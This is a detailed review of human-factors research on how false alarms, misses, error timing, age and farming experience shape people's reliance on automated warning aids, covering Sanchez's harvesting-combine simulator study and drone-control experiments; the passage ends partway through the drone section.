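# How the type and timing of automation errors, and experience with them, change human reliance

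## Two kinds of machine error and two kinds of reliance

Many jobs now pair a person with an automated aid, a system that detects, diagnoses or recommends something while the person makes the final decision. Examples include collision warnings in a cockpit, software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, the alarm panel of a chemical plant and spell-checkers. All of these aids make mistakes, so the people who use them have to decide how much to rely on them. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment, have been measuring that reliance for decades.

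Reliance means acting on an aid's alarms, or on its silence, without checking. How much people rely on an aid depends on more than how many errors it makes. An aid can raise a false alarm or miss a real problem, and it can err in its first minutes or after a long run without errors. Users also differ in age, occupation and how often they have seen the aid fail. People may therefore treat two aids with the same error count very differently. Some of that difference is sensible, and working out how much requires some theory.

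### A detector with a threshold

Much of the research describes an aid using signal detection theory, an account of how decisions are made from noisy measurements. The aid takes a reading, such as how close two aircraft are likely to come, and compares it with a threshold, the amount of evidence it needs before it signals. The target is whatever the aid is meant to find, such as a tumour, an enemy vehicle or a failing pump. If a target is present, a signal is a hit and silence is a miss. If no target is present, a signal is a false alarm and silence is a correct rejection.

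Errors arise because readings from harmless situations overlap with readings from dangerous ones. The theory measures this overlap by sensitivity (d′), the distance in standard deviations between the average reading with a target and the average reading without one. At a d′ of zero, the aid cannot distinguish the two. Better sensors or software raise d′, which allows the aid to make fewer errors of both kinds. Moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. Lowering it catches more faint targets but also flags more harmless readings that happen to be high, and raising it does the reverse.

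*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) gives full error counts for a display that warned student pilots of approaching traffic. Each run had 80 encounters, 46 of them real conflicts. With a neutral threshold, the display missed 10 conflicts and gave 10 false alarms. With a lower threshold, used in the second experiment, it missed 4 conflicts and gave 16 false alarms. The total stayed at 20 errors, but the display caught 91% of conflicts instead of 78% and gave alarms in 47% of harmless encounters instead of 29%.

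There is a formula for the best place to put the threshold. It uses β, the likelihood ratio at the threshold: how many times likelier the borderline reading is with a target present than without one. In the version that Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, set out, it comes to

best β = (chance of no target ÷ chance of a target) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

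where each cost is the gap in value between the wrong response and the right one. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, ran a mock quality-control task that makes an easy example. Forty per cent of the items were defective. A correct decision earned 1 point, rejecting a sound item lost 1 and accepting a defective item lost 2. The gaps are then 2 points for a false alarm and 3 for a miss, and the best β is (0.6 ÷ 0.4) × (2 ÷ 3), or exactly 1.

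The best alarm threshold is higher when targets are rare and lower when misses have serious consequences. In practice, designers worry mostly about misses. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes the resulting "fail-safe approach," in which designers set alarms to go off at the slightest deviation from normal and most of the alarms turn out to be false. According to Wickens and Colcombe, well over half of the alarms may be false in some systems that warn air traffic controllers of conflicts.

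### From the machine's error to the person's

A missed target or a false alarm does no harm until somebody acts on it or fails to act, so the person's error is named separately from the machine's. The standard terms, omission error and commission error, come from experiments by Skitka and colleagues on aviation monitoring tasks. An omission error happens when a person fails to act on a problem because the aid did not flag it. A commission error happens when a person follows the aid's wrong signal or advice, often despite better evidence. Both can come from automation bias, the tendency to let an aid's output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. That term goes back to a study by Mosier and colleagues of pilots in simulated flight.

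A miss by the machine can lead to an omission error by the person, and a false alarm or a bad recommendation can lead to a commission error. This correspondence is useful but loose, because false alarms can also lead people to miss targets. After enough false alarms, people respond late to the next alarm or ignore it, which the literature calls the cry-wolf effect. If that alarm is true, they can miss a target that the aid correctly warned them about, without having over-relied on the aid. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, describe another route. Every false prompt takes time to examine and dismiss, so a person who is short of time may not finish searching the rest of the screen. That person may then overlook a target without having conformed to the aid's advice. An investigator therefore can't learn much from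 a missed target alone about whether the operator trusted the machine too much.

### Compliance, and reliance on silence

Joachim Meyer, an industrial engineer, proposed that depending on a warning system consists of two behaviours. He first suggested this distinction after an experiment in which students ran a simulated production process with the help of a warning light (Meyer, 2001, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*). He then developed it into a general analysis in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004).

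Compliance is acting on the aid's alarm as if it were true. A compliant operator drops the current task and responds when the alarm sounds. Meyer used the term "reliance" for depending on the aid to signal any trouble while no alarm is sounding. An operator who relies on the aid in this way attends to other work and does not look at the raw data.

Compliance and reliance can be measured separately. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) had students search blurred grids of digits for the number 3, with a red or green cue beforehand in some blocks and no cue in others. From the students' answers, the researchers computed how much evidence each student needed before declaring a target. They measured compliance as how far this threshold dropped after a red cue, compared with the blocks without cues, and reliance as how far it rose after a green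 one. A score of zero on either measure means that the cue did not change the student's readiness to declare a target.

Researchers use the word "reliance" in different senses. Alberdi and colleagues mention a "generic sense" that covers any use of a device, which researchers usually assess by how much of the time people use it. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* uses Meyer's narrow meaning, the tendency to accept the absence of an alarm as a sign that nothing is wrong. Wiczorek and colleagues define it at one point as how far operators "dare to avoid taking precautions" while the aid indicates no problem, which emphasises the checks operators skip. Wickens and Colcombe avoid some of the confusion by using "dependence" as the general term. *Defining and measuring physicians' responses to clinical reminders* keeps both of Meyer's terms but adds two more responses, "spillover"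 and "reactance". A finding that false alarms reduce "reliance" can therefore mean different things in different papers. "Reliance on silence" is a clumsier name for the narrow sense, but it makes clear which behaviour is meant.

### What an alarm is worth and what a silence is worth

An operator who has just heard an alarm does not much care what share of all targets the aid detects. The useful number is the share of alarms that are true, which statisticians call the positive predictive value. For silences the matching number is the negative predictive value, the share of silent periods in which nothing is wrong:

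positive predictive value = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms)

negative predictive value = correct rejections ÷ (correct rejections + misses)

Take 1,000 events, of which 100 are real targets, and two aids that each make 50 errors.

| | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 98 | 52 |
| Misses | 2 | 48 |
| False alarms | 48 | 2 |
| Correct rejections | 852 | 898 |
| Overall accuracy | 95% | 95% |
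| Alarms that are true | 98 of 146 (67%) | 52 of 54 (96%) |
| Silences that are safe | 852 of 854 (99.8%) | 898 of 946 (95%) |

A brochure could honestly describe both aids as 95% accurate. With the false-alarm-prone aid, one alarm in three is wrong, while only one silence in 427 hides a target. With the miss-prone aid an alarm is almost certainly real, but about one silence in 20 hides something. Even the 95% for its silences flatters it, because 90% of the events were harmless to begin with. (The two are not quite the same detector at two settings, either. In signal detection terms the false-alarm-prone aid is the more sensitive one, with a d′ of about 3.7 against 2.9, and a simple count of errors conceals this.)

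Predictive values also depend on how common the targets are, so they can change when an aid is moved from one job to another. If the false-alarm-prone aid were used where only one event in 1,000 is a target, fewer than 2 in 100 of its alarms would be true, even with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate. Because so few alarms would be true, an operator who starts ignoring them after such a move has not necessarily become careless.

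Meyer therefore argues that compliance should depend only on the positive predictive value, and reliance on silence only on the negative predictive value. Once an alarm has sounded, the operator needs to know how often such alarms are true, and the reliability of the aid's silences doesn't affect that. Experimenters disagree about whether people actually keep compliance and reliance separate. With the false-alarm-prone aid in the table, a sensible operator would double-check alarms and do other work between them, whereas with the miss-prone aid the operator should respond to an alarm at once and keep looking when there is none.

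### Judging reliance against a standard

What counts as "sensible" in the last paragraph depends on how much time and attention checking takes and how much damage each kind of error does. Suppose that a check always reveals the truth but carries a penalty of 1 unit, that an unhandled target carries a penalty of 100, and that a needless response to a false alarm carries a penalty of 5.

With the false-alarm-prone aid, checking all 854 silences would cost 854 units and save only 200 by catching two missed targets, so it is not worthwhile. Checking its 146 alarms is worthwhile, because it costs 146 units and prevents needless responses that would cost 240. With the miss-prone aid, it is better to check the silences and not the alarms. Checking its 946 silences costs 946 units and saves 4,800, while checking its 54 alarms would cost 54 and save only 10. The best policy costs 346 units in total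 with the false-alarm-prone aid and 956 with the miss-prone one. Checking every event without an aid would cost 1,000, so with these costs the miss-prone aid saves only 44 units, which helps explain why designers accept so many false alarms.

A check is worthwhile when the chance that the aid is wrong, multiplied by the cost of that error, exceeds the cost of the check. The answers therefore change with the assumed costs. If an unhandled target cost 1,000 units, two hidden targets would justify checking all 854 silences of the false-alarm-prone aid. If it cost only 10, even the miss-prone aid's silences would not be worth checking.

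Over-reliance and under-reliance are defined by a rule of this kind. Over-reliance is depending on the aid when checking is the better policy. Under-reliance is checking the aid, or rejecting its output, when depending on it is the better policy. Parasuraman and Riley's terms, "misuse" and "disuse", are also common. All these terms describe the operator's policy, not the outcome. An operator who does not check when the false-alarm-prone aid is silent will miss two targets in every 1,000 events. An accident investigator who found an unchecked display and a missed target might well write "over-reliance" in the report, although the operator had followed the best policy available at the original prices. An operator who checks everything and never misses a target may be under-relying by a wide margin.

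Unlike in the example, real checks do not always reveal the truth. A radiologist who looks at a film again may still see an ambiguous shadow. The person and the aid are then both imperfect detectors, and the person has to decide how much the aid's output should shift their own threshold for acting. Meyer and Kuchar work through a case in which the person and the aid each have a d′ of 1, targets are as common as non-targets, and a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm. Because misses are worse than false alarms, a person working alone should act even when their own evidence is up to 2 to 1 against a target. After an alarm, they should act unless their own evidence is nearly 4 to 1 against. Without an alarm, they should act only if it is at least about 1.4 to 1 in favour.

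The person needs two thresholds, one for when the aid sounds an alarm and one for when it stays silent. The consequences of errors move both thresholds together. The gap between them, measured on a logarithmic scale, depends only on how good the aid is, so it is the same for skilled and unskilled operators. Researchers can therefore measure trust without a questionnaire by dividing the gap a person uses by the gap that the aid's quality warrants. A ratio of 1 means the person gives the aid the right weight, a higher ratio means too much weight, and a lower one means too little.

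By this measure people err in both directions, but not at random. In Douer and Meyer's quality-control task, 60 students judged whether rectangles came from a long or a short batch, with help from a red or green light. Students whose own judgement was poor (a d′ of 1) should have relied heavily on the better of two aids, which had a d′ of 2.3. Their gap averaged 2.0, about half the optimal 3.9, and their combined sensitivity with the aid was 2.0, lower than the aid's alone. Students with good judgement and the weaker aid had exactly the right gap on average. Wiczorek and colleagues found the same shortfall in their digit searches. In the groups with the better cues, always following the cue would have given a d′ of 3.03, but the students reached 2.05 in their first block with cues and 2.39 in their second.

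People make the opposite error with useless aids. The students in Meyer's 2001 experiment kept responding until the end of the experiment to a warning light that carried no information. Meyer and Kuchar conclude from the two results that people give too little weight to good aids and too much to useless ones. People do adjust to the quality of an aid, but not far enough. Most of this evidence comes from students doing short, artificial tasks with nothing else to attend to, so a controller on a night shift may not behave the same way.

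Operators' other tasks strongly affect how much they rely on an aid. Wickens and Dixon suggest that operators may know an aid is unreliable and still depend on it because they need their attention for those tasks. Checking disrupts other work more when the workload is heavy, so an operator who on a quiet shift checks for problems even when the aid gives no alert can be right to stop doing so on a busy one. Wickens and Dixon therefore doubted the common explanation that operators miss what the aid missed because of "complacency". Moray also objected to the term, as Alberdi and colleagues recount, because it blames the operator when the problem often lies in the design of the tool.

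## The harvesting-combine experiment: error type, timing, age and farming experience in one study

An observer can't easily tell whether an operator has stopped checking an automated aid, because a glance at the raw data usually leaves no record. Sanchez (2006), in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance on an Automated Aid*, recorded these glances by requiring a keypress for each one. Participants drove a simulated harvesting combine while an alarm warned them of deer in their path. Some were students, some were between 65 and 75, and some had driven real combines and tractors. The alarm's errors varied in type and timing. Sanchez, Rogers, Fisk and Rovira published the study as a journal article in 2014.

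### The cab, the deer and the drifting square

The screen had three windows. The top one showed the view from the cab, but only while the participant held down the spacebar. The lower-left one held the aid, an indicator that turned from white to red and read "AVOID" when it detected a deer. The lower-right one held an unautomated steering task. A square kept drifting away from the middle of a box and reached the edge in 1.2 to 1.4 seconds unless the participant pressed the opposite arrow key. After a correction, it rested in the middle for a second or two before drifting again. The program accepted only one key at a time, so participants could not steer while looking outside.

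A deer stayed in view for 15 seconds, and the participant had to press the enter key within that time to drive around it. The score was in acres, and participants lost one acre for each collision, each swerve when there was neither a deer nor an alarm, and every 15 cumulative seconds the square spent at the edge.

In real life, a false alarm usually has milder consequences than a missed obstacle. Sanchez made the consequences equal so that any difference in behaviour would come from the type of error. The instructions therefore included a story in which a false alarm meant that the aid had detected an obstacle beside the vehicle's path, and anyone who swerved would hit it. Pressing enter on a false alarm and failing to press it on a miss both led to a collision and the loss of one acre.

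Each session lasted an hour and consisted of 240 events of 15 seconds. In 179 of them there was no deer and no alarm, and in 50 the aid correctly detected a deer. The aid erred in the other 11, so it was 95.4% accurate for everyone. The first ten errors were either all false alarms or all misses. Sanchez called the last one, which was of the opposite type, the exception error. The ten uniform errors gave people a fair chance to learn which type of error their aid tended to make. In an earlier thesis by Johnson, each group that saw mostly one type of error also saw three of the other type, and in one group the second error was already one of those three.

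| | False-alarm group | Miss group |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 50 | 50 |
| False alarms | 10 | 1 |
| Silences with no deer | 179 | 179 |
| Misses | 1 | 10 |
| Alarms that were true | 50 of 60 (83%) | 50 of 51 (98%) |
| Silences that were safe | 179 of 180 (99.4%) | 179 of 189 (95%) |

The two aids had nearly the same signal detection sensitivity (d′ of about 3.7 and 3.5) and differed mainly in their threshold. If people follow the predictive values, the false-alarm group should check alarms and ignore the outside view the rest of the time, and the miss group should do the reverse.

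The experimenters told participants only that the aid was "very reliable, but not perfect," and gave them none of these numbers. But each participant had seen one miss and one false alarm during practice, so they all knew that both could happen.

### Each group checked where its aid failed

The main experiment had 120 participants: 60 students at the Georgia Institute of Technology, with an average age of 19.5, and 60 older adults from around Atlanta, with an average age of 69.6. Each combination of age group, error type and timing had ten people. Sanchez counted the events in which a person looked outside at least once, and ignored repeat looks within the same event because people were often just double-checking.

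The table below compares the two error types across all ages and timings. The effect size, η², is the share of the variation in a measure associated with error type once the other factors are set aside. Sanchez shows most group averages only as bars on charts, but the gaps between groups can be calculated from the sums of squares in the appendix.

| Measure | Approximate gap | η² |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms checked | False-alarm group, 11 more | 0.33 |
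| Silences in which people looked outside | Miss group, 40 more | 0.17 |
| Trust, on a scale from 1 to 7 | False-alarm group, 0.75 higher | 0.12 |
| Acres lost in the steering task | Miss group, 1.3 more | 0.07 |
| Errors in avoiding deer | Miss group, 3.2 more | 0.17 |

So both groups behaved roughly as they should have, given the predictive values. Measured by the total number of looks alone, the miss group relied on its aid less (η² = 0.08), but it trusted the aid more than the other group did whenever an alarm sounded.

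Much of the gap of 11 for alarms, which looks like the strongest result in the table, could come from the groups hearing different numbers of alarms. The false-alarm group heard 60 and the miss group 51, so a person who checked every alarm would have scored nine higher in the false-alarm group. Unequal numbers explain less of the gap for silences, since the miss group had only nine more silences but looked outside in about 40 more. A separate analysis of only the 50 true alarms, which both groups heard, also found a difference among the students, but not until late in the session.

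The false-alarm group trusted its aid more than the miss group did, although the two groups' estimates of the aid's reliability did not differ significantly. Sanchez had predicted the opposite, expecting false alarms to reduce trust more than misses with equal consequences because false alarms are conspicuous and annoying. A plausible reason for the result is workload. The false-alarm group only had to look outside when an alarm sounded, so it could concentrate on steering for about three-quarters of the session, while the miss group had to keep looking outside during those periods.

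The correlations fit this reading. People who looked outside more when the system was silent gave lower trust ratings (r = −0.34), but people who checked more alarms gave slightly higher ones (r = 0.20). A single question about trust in "the system" therefore seems to mostly measure how people feel about its silences, and an experimenter who asked only that question would have learned very little about how they respond to its alarms.

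The extra collisions in the miss group don't show that its members were less careful, because misses take more checking to catch than false alarms. A person has to look outside 189 times without prompting to catch ten misses, but only 60 times, each time prompted by the aid, to catch ten false alarms.

Sanchez argues that researchers mostly see the cry-wolf effect when participants cannot check an alarm and can only express doubt by ignoring it. People who can check tend to do so. On this account, the false-alarm group complied less readily but did not ignore the alarms.

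### A quick change in silence and a slow one for alarms

Sanchez plotted the share of each ten-person group that looked outside for each event and fitted a straight line to the data from each half-hour, because totals for the hour don't show how people's habits developed.

Nearly all the students whose aid made errors throughout the session looked outside at first, whether or not the aid sounded an alarm. When the aid was silent, the share of the false-alarm group who looked outside fell from 96% to 18% within half an hour and stayed below a third after that. In the miss group it fell only from 83% to 67%, then held at about 65%. The groups took longer to differ in their response to alarms. After half an hour, 76% of the false-alarm group and 70% of the miss group were still checking them, but by the end of the hour the figures were 83% and 12%.

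Sanchez attributes the delay to salience. A red "AVOID" light draws attention and prompts people to look outside, whereas a white light that stays white does not, so people find it easier to skip checking when there is no alarm than when there is one.

An explanation that fits at least as well is that people learned about silences faster simply because a session contained three or four times as many silences as alarms. The fitted line has about 74% of the false-alarm group still looking outside after about 25 silences, and about 70% of the miss group still checking after about 25 true alarms. Measured by number of events instead of minutes, the students adjusted to alarms about as fast as to silence. The miss group also had a reason to wait, because one of the nine alarms it heard in the first practice run was false.

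The tests behind these curves are weaker than they look because Sanchez treated each event as a separate observation, although the same ten people produced all of them. Someone who checks one alarm will probably check the next, so 90 silences aren't 90 independent pieces of evidence. A large result in such a test shows that these two groups of ten students behaved differently, but it is much weaker evidence that other students would differ in the same way.

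This can give misleading results. In one version of the task, for example, the aid made no errors for the first 30 minutes, so the "false-alarm" and "miss" groups had exactly the same aid during that time. The test still found a significant difference in how often the students looked outside during silence (η² = 0.12), which could only reflect which people happened to be in which group. The early split in silence described above is no bigger in the first half-hour (η² = 0.11). It is more believable than its size alone would suggest, because the lines move steadily apart and η² reaches 0.60 in the second half-hour. Still, none of these tests is reliable on its own. The comparisons of hourly totals in the table do not have this problem, because they used one figure per person.

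### Errors early, late or throughout

Sanchez used three schedules, each with 11 errors. In the "throughout" schedule, ten errors were spread over the first 57 minutes and the exception error came in minute 58. In the "first half" schedule, all the errors came in the first 30 minutes, and in the "second half" schedule, they all came after that.

Participants rated their trust at the end, and timing (η² = 0.30) affected the ratings more than error type did. People who encountered the errors in the second half trusted the aid less than people on the other two schedules. They also gave lower estimates of its reliability (η² = 0.15 for timing), although this difference came almost entirely from the older adults.

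Sanchez attributes this mainly to recency, since the second-half group had just watched the aid fail ten times. Another explanation in the dissertation is that half an hour without errors may have raised people's expectations, which the errors then disappointed. Because this group had both a long error-free run and recent errors, the final ratings can't be used to separate the two explanations. Collecting ratings every few minutes might have made that possible.

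The groups ranked differently on how often they looked outside than on how much trust they reported. The group with errors throughout looked outside most, but it differed reliably only from the first-half group (η² = 0.07). The second-half group reported the least trust but did not check the most. This must be partly because its total includes 30 minutes with a perfect aid, when checking declined.

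Over that faultless half-hour, which included about 30 correct alarms, the share of students who checked alarms fell from 95% to 52% in the group that would later get false alarms, and from 82% to 59% in the group that would later get misses. The share who looked outside when no alarm sounded fell further, from 82% to 31% and from 70% to 13% respectively.

When the errors began, the students adjusted quickly. On the other two schedules the groups took about 30 minutes of errors to diverge in how they treated alarms, but here they took about 12. Sanchez suggests that people who already know a system can read its errors better. This is reasonable, but only the students with false alarms changed direction. They went back to checking, from 63% at the start of the second half-hour to 99% at the end. Those with misses kept checking less, from 54% to 36%. By then they had heard dozens of alarms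 without a false one, so they had already learned much of what they needed to know about their aid's alarms during the faultless half-hour.

Under the first-half schedule, how well students recovered once the errors stopped depended on the type of error. Students who had experienced misses looked outside less and less when the alarm was silent, with checking falling from 74% to 45% over the error-free half-hour. Students who had experienced false alarms barely changed, and 60% of them were still checking alarms at the end. Sanchez had expected more recovery because earlier studies had found that trust returns soon after a fault. But nobody had told the students that the aid had stopped making errors, and those who had seen ten false alarms in half an hour had some reason to keep checking.

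The experiment also provides partial evidence for a first-failure effect, a sharper drop in reliance after the first error than after later ones. Sanchez counted how many of the ten students in each group looked outside just before and just after the first error. The table shows the change in that number.

| Looks outside | Errors in second half | Errors in first half | Errors throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
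| During alarms, miss group | +5 | −1 | 0 |
| During alarms, false-alarm group | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| In silence, miss group | +1 | −4 | +1 |
| In silence, false-alarm group | +1 | 0 | 0 |

After a faultless half-hour, the first error sent several students back to checking alarms. On the other schedules, the first error came in the second minute, when almost everyone was already checking, so few could start. Sanchez similarly says that people who expect little of an aid can't lower their expectations much when it fails. But these changes involve very few students. The number checking also changed by three in one group on the first-half schedule, and by four in the opposite direction in another.

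The +5 is also curious because those students had just experienced a miss, which is no evidence that the aid's alarms are false, yet half of the group began to check alarms. If the result held in a larger sample, it would count against Meyer's view that people should keep their trust in alarms separate from their trust in silence, at least as a description of what they do just after a surprise.

### Older adults trusted the aid more and checked its alarms more

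The older adults rated their trust about 0.8 points higher than the students on the seven-point scale (η² = 0.14) and estimated the aid's reliability about four percentage points higher (η² = 0.04). Both differences disappeared on the second-half schedule, where older adults' ratings dropped the most. Sanchez interprets the high ratings as a sign that the aid was more valuable to older adults because they found doing the two tasks together much harder. They lost about 3.7 more acres in steering than the students (η² = 0.37) and made about 3.6 more errors in avoiding deer (η² = 0.21).

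Yet they checked about five more alarms per session than the students (η² = 0.09), the opposite of what one would predict from the questionnaire alone. When no alarm sounded, there was no reliable difference between the age groups.

The age difference was clearest on the schedule with errors throughout. By the end of the hour, the students in the miss group had mostly stopped checking alarms, but nearly all the older adults in that group were still checking them, even though every alarm had been true until minute 58. In the second half-hour they checked more than the older adults whose aid gave false alarms. The older groups did not diverge on the first-half schedule either, and they showed no clear move towards accepting alarms after 30 minutes without an error.

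This was a problem for people who were already struggling with the steering, because they had to take their hands off it each time they looked outside. Sanchez suggests that older people are more cautious about a system they know can be wrong, or that a conspicuous alarm makes it harder for them to work out what kind of errors the aid makes.

On the second-half schedule, after half an hour with a perfect aid, the older adults did respond to alarms differently depending on the error type, almost as the students had. Those given false alarms went back to checking nearly every alarm, while those given misses checked fewer and fewer (η² = 0.55, in the test that treats events as independent). Sanchez concludes that older adults do adjust to the aid but take longer to do so.

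That is a generous reading of the evidence on alarms. On two of the three schedules, the older adults did not adjust to alarms in the hour they had, and the third schedule involves 20 people. They may well have adjusted in a second hour, but the sessions were too short to test this. Alternatively, a start without errors may matter more to them than extra time. The first possibility would call for longer practice, and the second for practice that begins without errors.

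The older participants also showed no sign of being slow to rely on the aid's silence. With errors throughout, the older false-alarm group looked outside less during silence than the older miss group from early on, and the difference between the groups in the first half-hour was much larger than among the students (η² = 0.53 against 0.11). Some of this difference was probably luck, since the fitted line has only 45% of the older false-alarm group looking outside at the very start, before the aid had made an error.

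Error type affected the older adults' task performance more than the students'. The students steered about equally well with either kind of aid, but the older adults let the square reach the edge significantly more often when their aid missed deer. They also failed to avoid a larger share of the deer than the students did, but only in the miss groups. These results suggest that designers would help older users by lowering the alarm threshold and accepting more false alarms, at least when alarms are as infrequent as they were here.

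### The farmers kept checking alarms

Sanchez also took the simulator to Iowa and Illinois, where 20 men aged 19 to 29 who had experience with tractors and combines did the task with errors throughout. Sanchez compared them with the 20 students who had followed the same schedule.

The farmers checked about seven more alarms than the students (η² = 0.25), but the two groups did not differ in their ratings of trust or reliability, so the ratings again failed to reflect behavior. Most of the extra checking came from farmers whose aid missed deer. Students whose aid missed deer gradually accepted the alarms, but Sanchez reports that 70% or more of the farmers kept checking throughout. However, the fitted line for these farmers slopes down in the second half-hour and ends at about half of the group, compared with 12% of the students, which looks more like slow adjustment than refusal.

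During the first half-hour, farmers in the miss group looked outside less often when the aid was silent, even though it was missing deer. Their rate of looking fell from 92% to about 45%, then rose to about two-thirds by the end. According to Sanchez, most automated systems on farm vehicles have low thresholds, so their failures are usually false alarms. Farmers used to these systems would assume that a silent aid means an empty field, and would need some collisions to unlearn this. The same experience would also give them a reason to keep checking alarms.

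Sanchez offers two more explanations for the alarms. Farm automation seldom fails unless something has broken permanently, so farmers may have taken a single error to mean that the whole system was faulty. They also know how costly a collision is when it disables an expensive machine in the middle of the harvest, so a penalty of one acre may not have seemed realistic to them.

These guesses are sensible, but the comparison cannot test them. The farmers took part in a separate experiment, in another part of the country, on a laptop instead of a desktop monitor. They were all male and about four years older than the students. They also averaged about 63 on a timed symbol-matching test, compared with about 73 for the students. The older adults, who scored lower still, were the other group that kept checking alarms. Farming experience might have nothing to do with the checking. People who work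 more slowly through a demanding pair of tasks may just take longer to notice that an aid's alarms are always true.

Earlier evidence points the other way. Riley found in 1996 that pilots, who use a great deal of automation, were more willing than students to rely on a faulty aid. Sanchez replies that Riley's task, telling letters from numbers, was too unlike flying to bring out a pilot's habits. If so, the effect of experience depends on whether a task resembles the person's job closely enough for old expectations to carry over, and "experience with automation" is too broad a category to predict reliance.

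### Was it a mistake to miss the exception error?

Near the end of the series of errors, participants encountered one exception error, which was a miss for people used to false alarms and a false alarm for people used to misses. Of the 140 participants in the two experiments, 123 had a collision. Only 12.1% of participants caught the exception error, whereas they caught 54% of the other errors.

Sanchez treats this as evidence that people had adapted their checking to the common error, which left them vulnerable to the rare one. The direction is surely right, but the size of the effect is hard to reconcile with the other data. The fitted lines imply that about half of the 70 people in the miss groups were still looking outside during a typical alarm when their false alarm came, and a look would have shown an empty field. Yet only 17 people in the whole study avoided the collision, including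 those in the false-alarm groups. Some participants may have pressed enter before they looked, or looked, saw no deer and believed the alarm anyway. Sanchez does not break the 17 down by group, so there is no way to tell. The 12.1% should not be read as the share of people who were still checking.

If most participants had stopped checking, whether they were relying too much on the automation would depend on how much steering time each check took. Participants lost one acre for every error and one acre for 15 seconds with the square at the edge. These penalties can be used to calculate how much steering time a person could lose per check before checking lost more acres than it saved.

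| Policy | Looks needed | Errors to catch | Pays if a look costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check alarms, false-alarm group | 60 | 10 | 2.5 seconds at the edge |
| Look outside in silence, miss group | 189 | 10 | 0.8 seconds |
| Check alarms, miss group | 51 | 1 | 0.3 seconds |
| Look outside in silence, false-alarm group | 180 | 1 | 0.08 seconds |

The differences between the two groups give a very rough estimate of how much looking outside actually hurt steering. The miss group looked outside in about 29 more events than the false-alarm group and lost about 1.3 more acres in steering, which is about two-thirds of a second at the edge for each additional event with a look. At this rate, the first two policies in the table save more acres than they lose and the last two do not, so a person playing for points would do best to check for the common error and accept the rare one. Most of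 the students eventually did this. Someone in the false-alarm group who kept a full watch for the one missed deer would have lost nearly eight acres to save one.

By that standard, the students who missed the exception error were not over-relying. The older adults and farmers who kept checking alarms that were almost always true were, if anything, under-relying. No one could have predicted the exception error from the earlier pattern of the session. The false-alarm group had not encountered a miss since practice.

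The estimate depends on skill. An average look lasted 0.87 seconds. After a correction, the square rested for at least one second and then took at least 1.2 more to reach the edge, so a person who always looked immediately after correcting could have checked every event without losing any steering time. For such a player, every policy in the table is worthwhile and the perfect score is zero acres lost. Sanchez reports that nobody achieved that score. Nobody followed the aid blindly either, which would have meant accepting all 11 collisions.

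It depends even more on the equal penalties. Sanchez gives the example of a system that detects ice on an aircraft's wings. Its designers set a low threshold because a miss could bring the aircraft down, so the crew gets many false alarms and very few misses. Crew members who adapt as the students did will check the alarms but stop worrying when the system is silent, so they are unlikely to catch a miss, the error the designers feared most. In the simulator, keeping watch through all 180 silences would have become worthwhile once the penalty for hitting a deer reached about eight acres instead of one.

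## Drone control and air traffic alerts: are false alarms worse than misses?

Participants in the combine simulator coped better with false alarms than with misses. At about the same time, researchers at the University of Illinois concluded the opposite about people who flew simulated drones. In one of their experiments, false alarms even made participants rely less on the alarm's silence, which in Meyer's analysis only misses should do. The disagreement matters because most designers set their alarms to accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses.

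### One pilot, three tasks and an aid for the gauges

In the Illinois simulation, one person flew an unmanned aircraft. The pilot flew to a set of coordinates, circled the target there, zoomed in with a camera and answered a question about it, such as which weapons stood on the south side of a building. On the way, the pilot also looked for small camouflaged targets in the camera view. Finally, the pilot was supposed to watch gauges showing the health of the aircraft's systems and report any failure. An automated aid monitored the same gauges and sounded an alert when it detected a failure.

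Dixon and Wickens (2006) reported two experiments of this kind in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, with 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots. Schuler (2024) writes in *Navigating Imperfect Automation* that the unreliable aids gave ten correct alerts and made either five false alarms or five misses, for a reliability of 67%. People did worse at dealing with system failures when the aid was prone to false alarms, and worse at their other tasks when it was prone to misses.

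Dixon and Wickens took this as support for Meyer's distinction. They argued that false alarms reduce pilots' compliance with alerts, while misses reduce their reliance on the alarm's silence, so they keep checking the gauges and have less attention left for flying and searching. They called compliance and reliance "relatively independent of each other."

The glances were still inferred from how well people performed. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), a follow-up that was published earlier, recorded where 39 student pilots looked. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that the researchers called 60% reliable. The researchers told the pilots whether the aid was perfect and, if not, which way it tended to err.

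The 60% reliability figure comes from counting four errors against ten system failures, and it excludes the time when the aid was correctly silent. One group had three false alarms and one miss, and the other had three misses and one false alarm. By the same calculation, the combine aid, which was 95% accurate over all its events, would have been only about 80% reliable.

In the table, "busy" means the pilot was inspecting a target when the gauge failed, and "quiet" means the pilot was only flying and keeping watch.

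| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected, busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Time to report a failure, busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Time to report a failure, quiet | 7.2 s | 2.2 s | 3.0 s | 3.4 s |
| First look at the gauges, busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Looking time spent on gauges, quiet | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
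| Looking time spent on camera view, quiet | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |
| Camouflaged targets found, quiet | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

In quiet periods, every group detected every failure, and even the unreliable aids cut detection time by more than half. When pilots were busy, those without an aid still caught 92% of the failures, but those with the false-alarm-prone aid caught only 42%, although the aid itself missed only one failure in ten.

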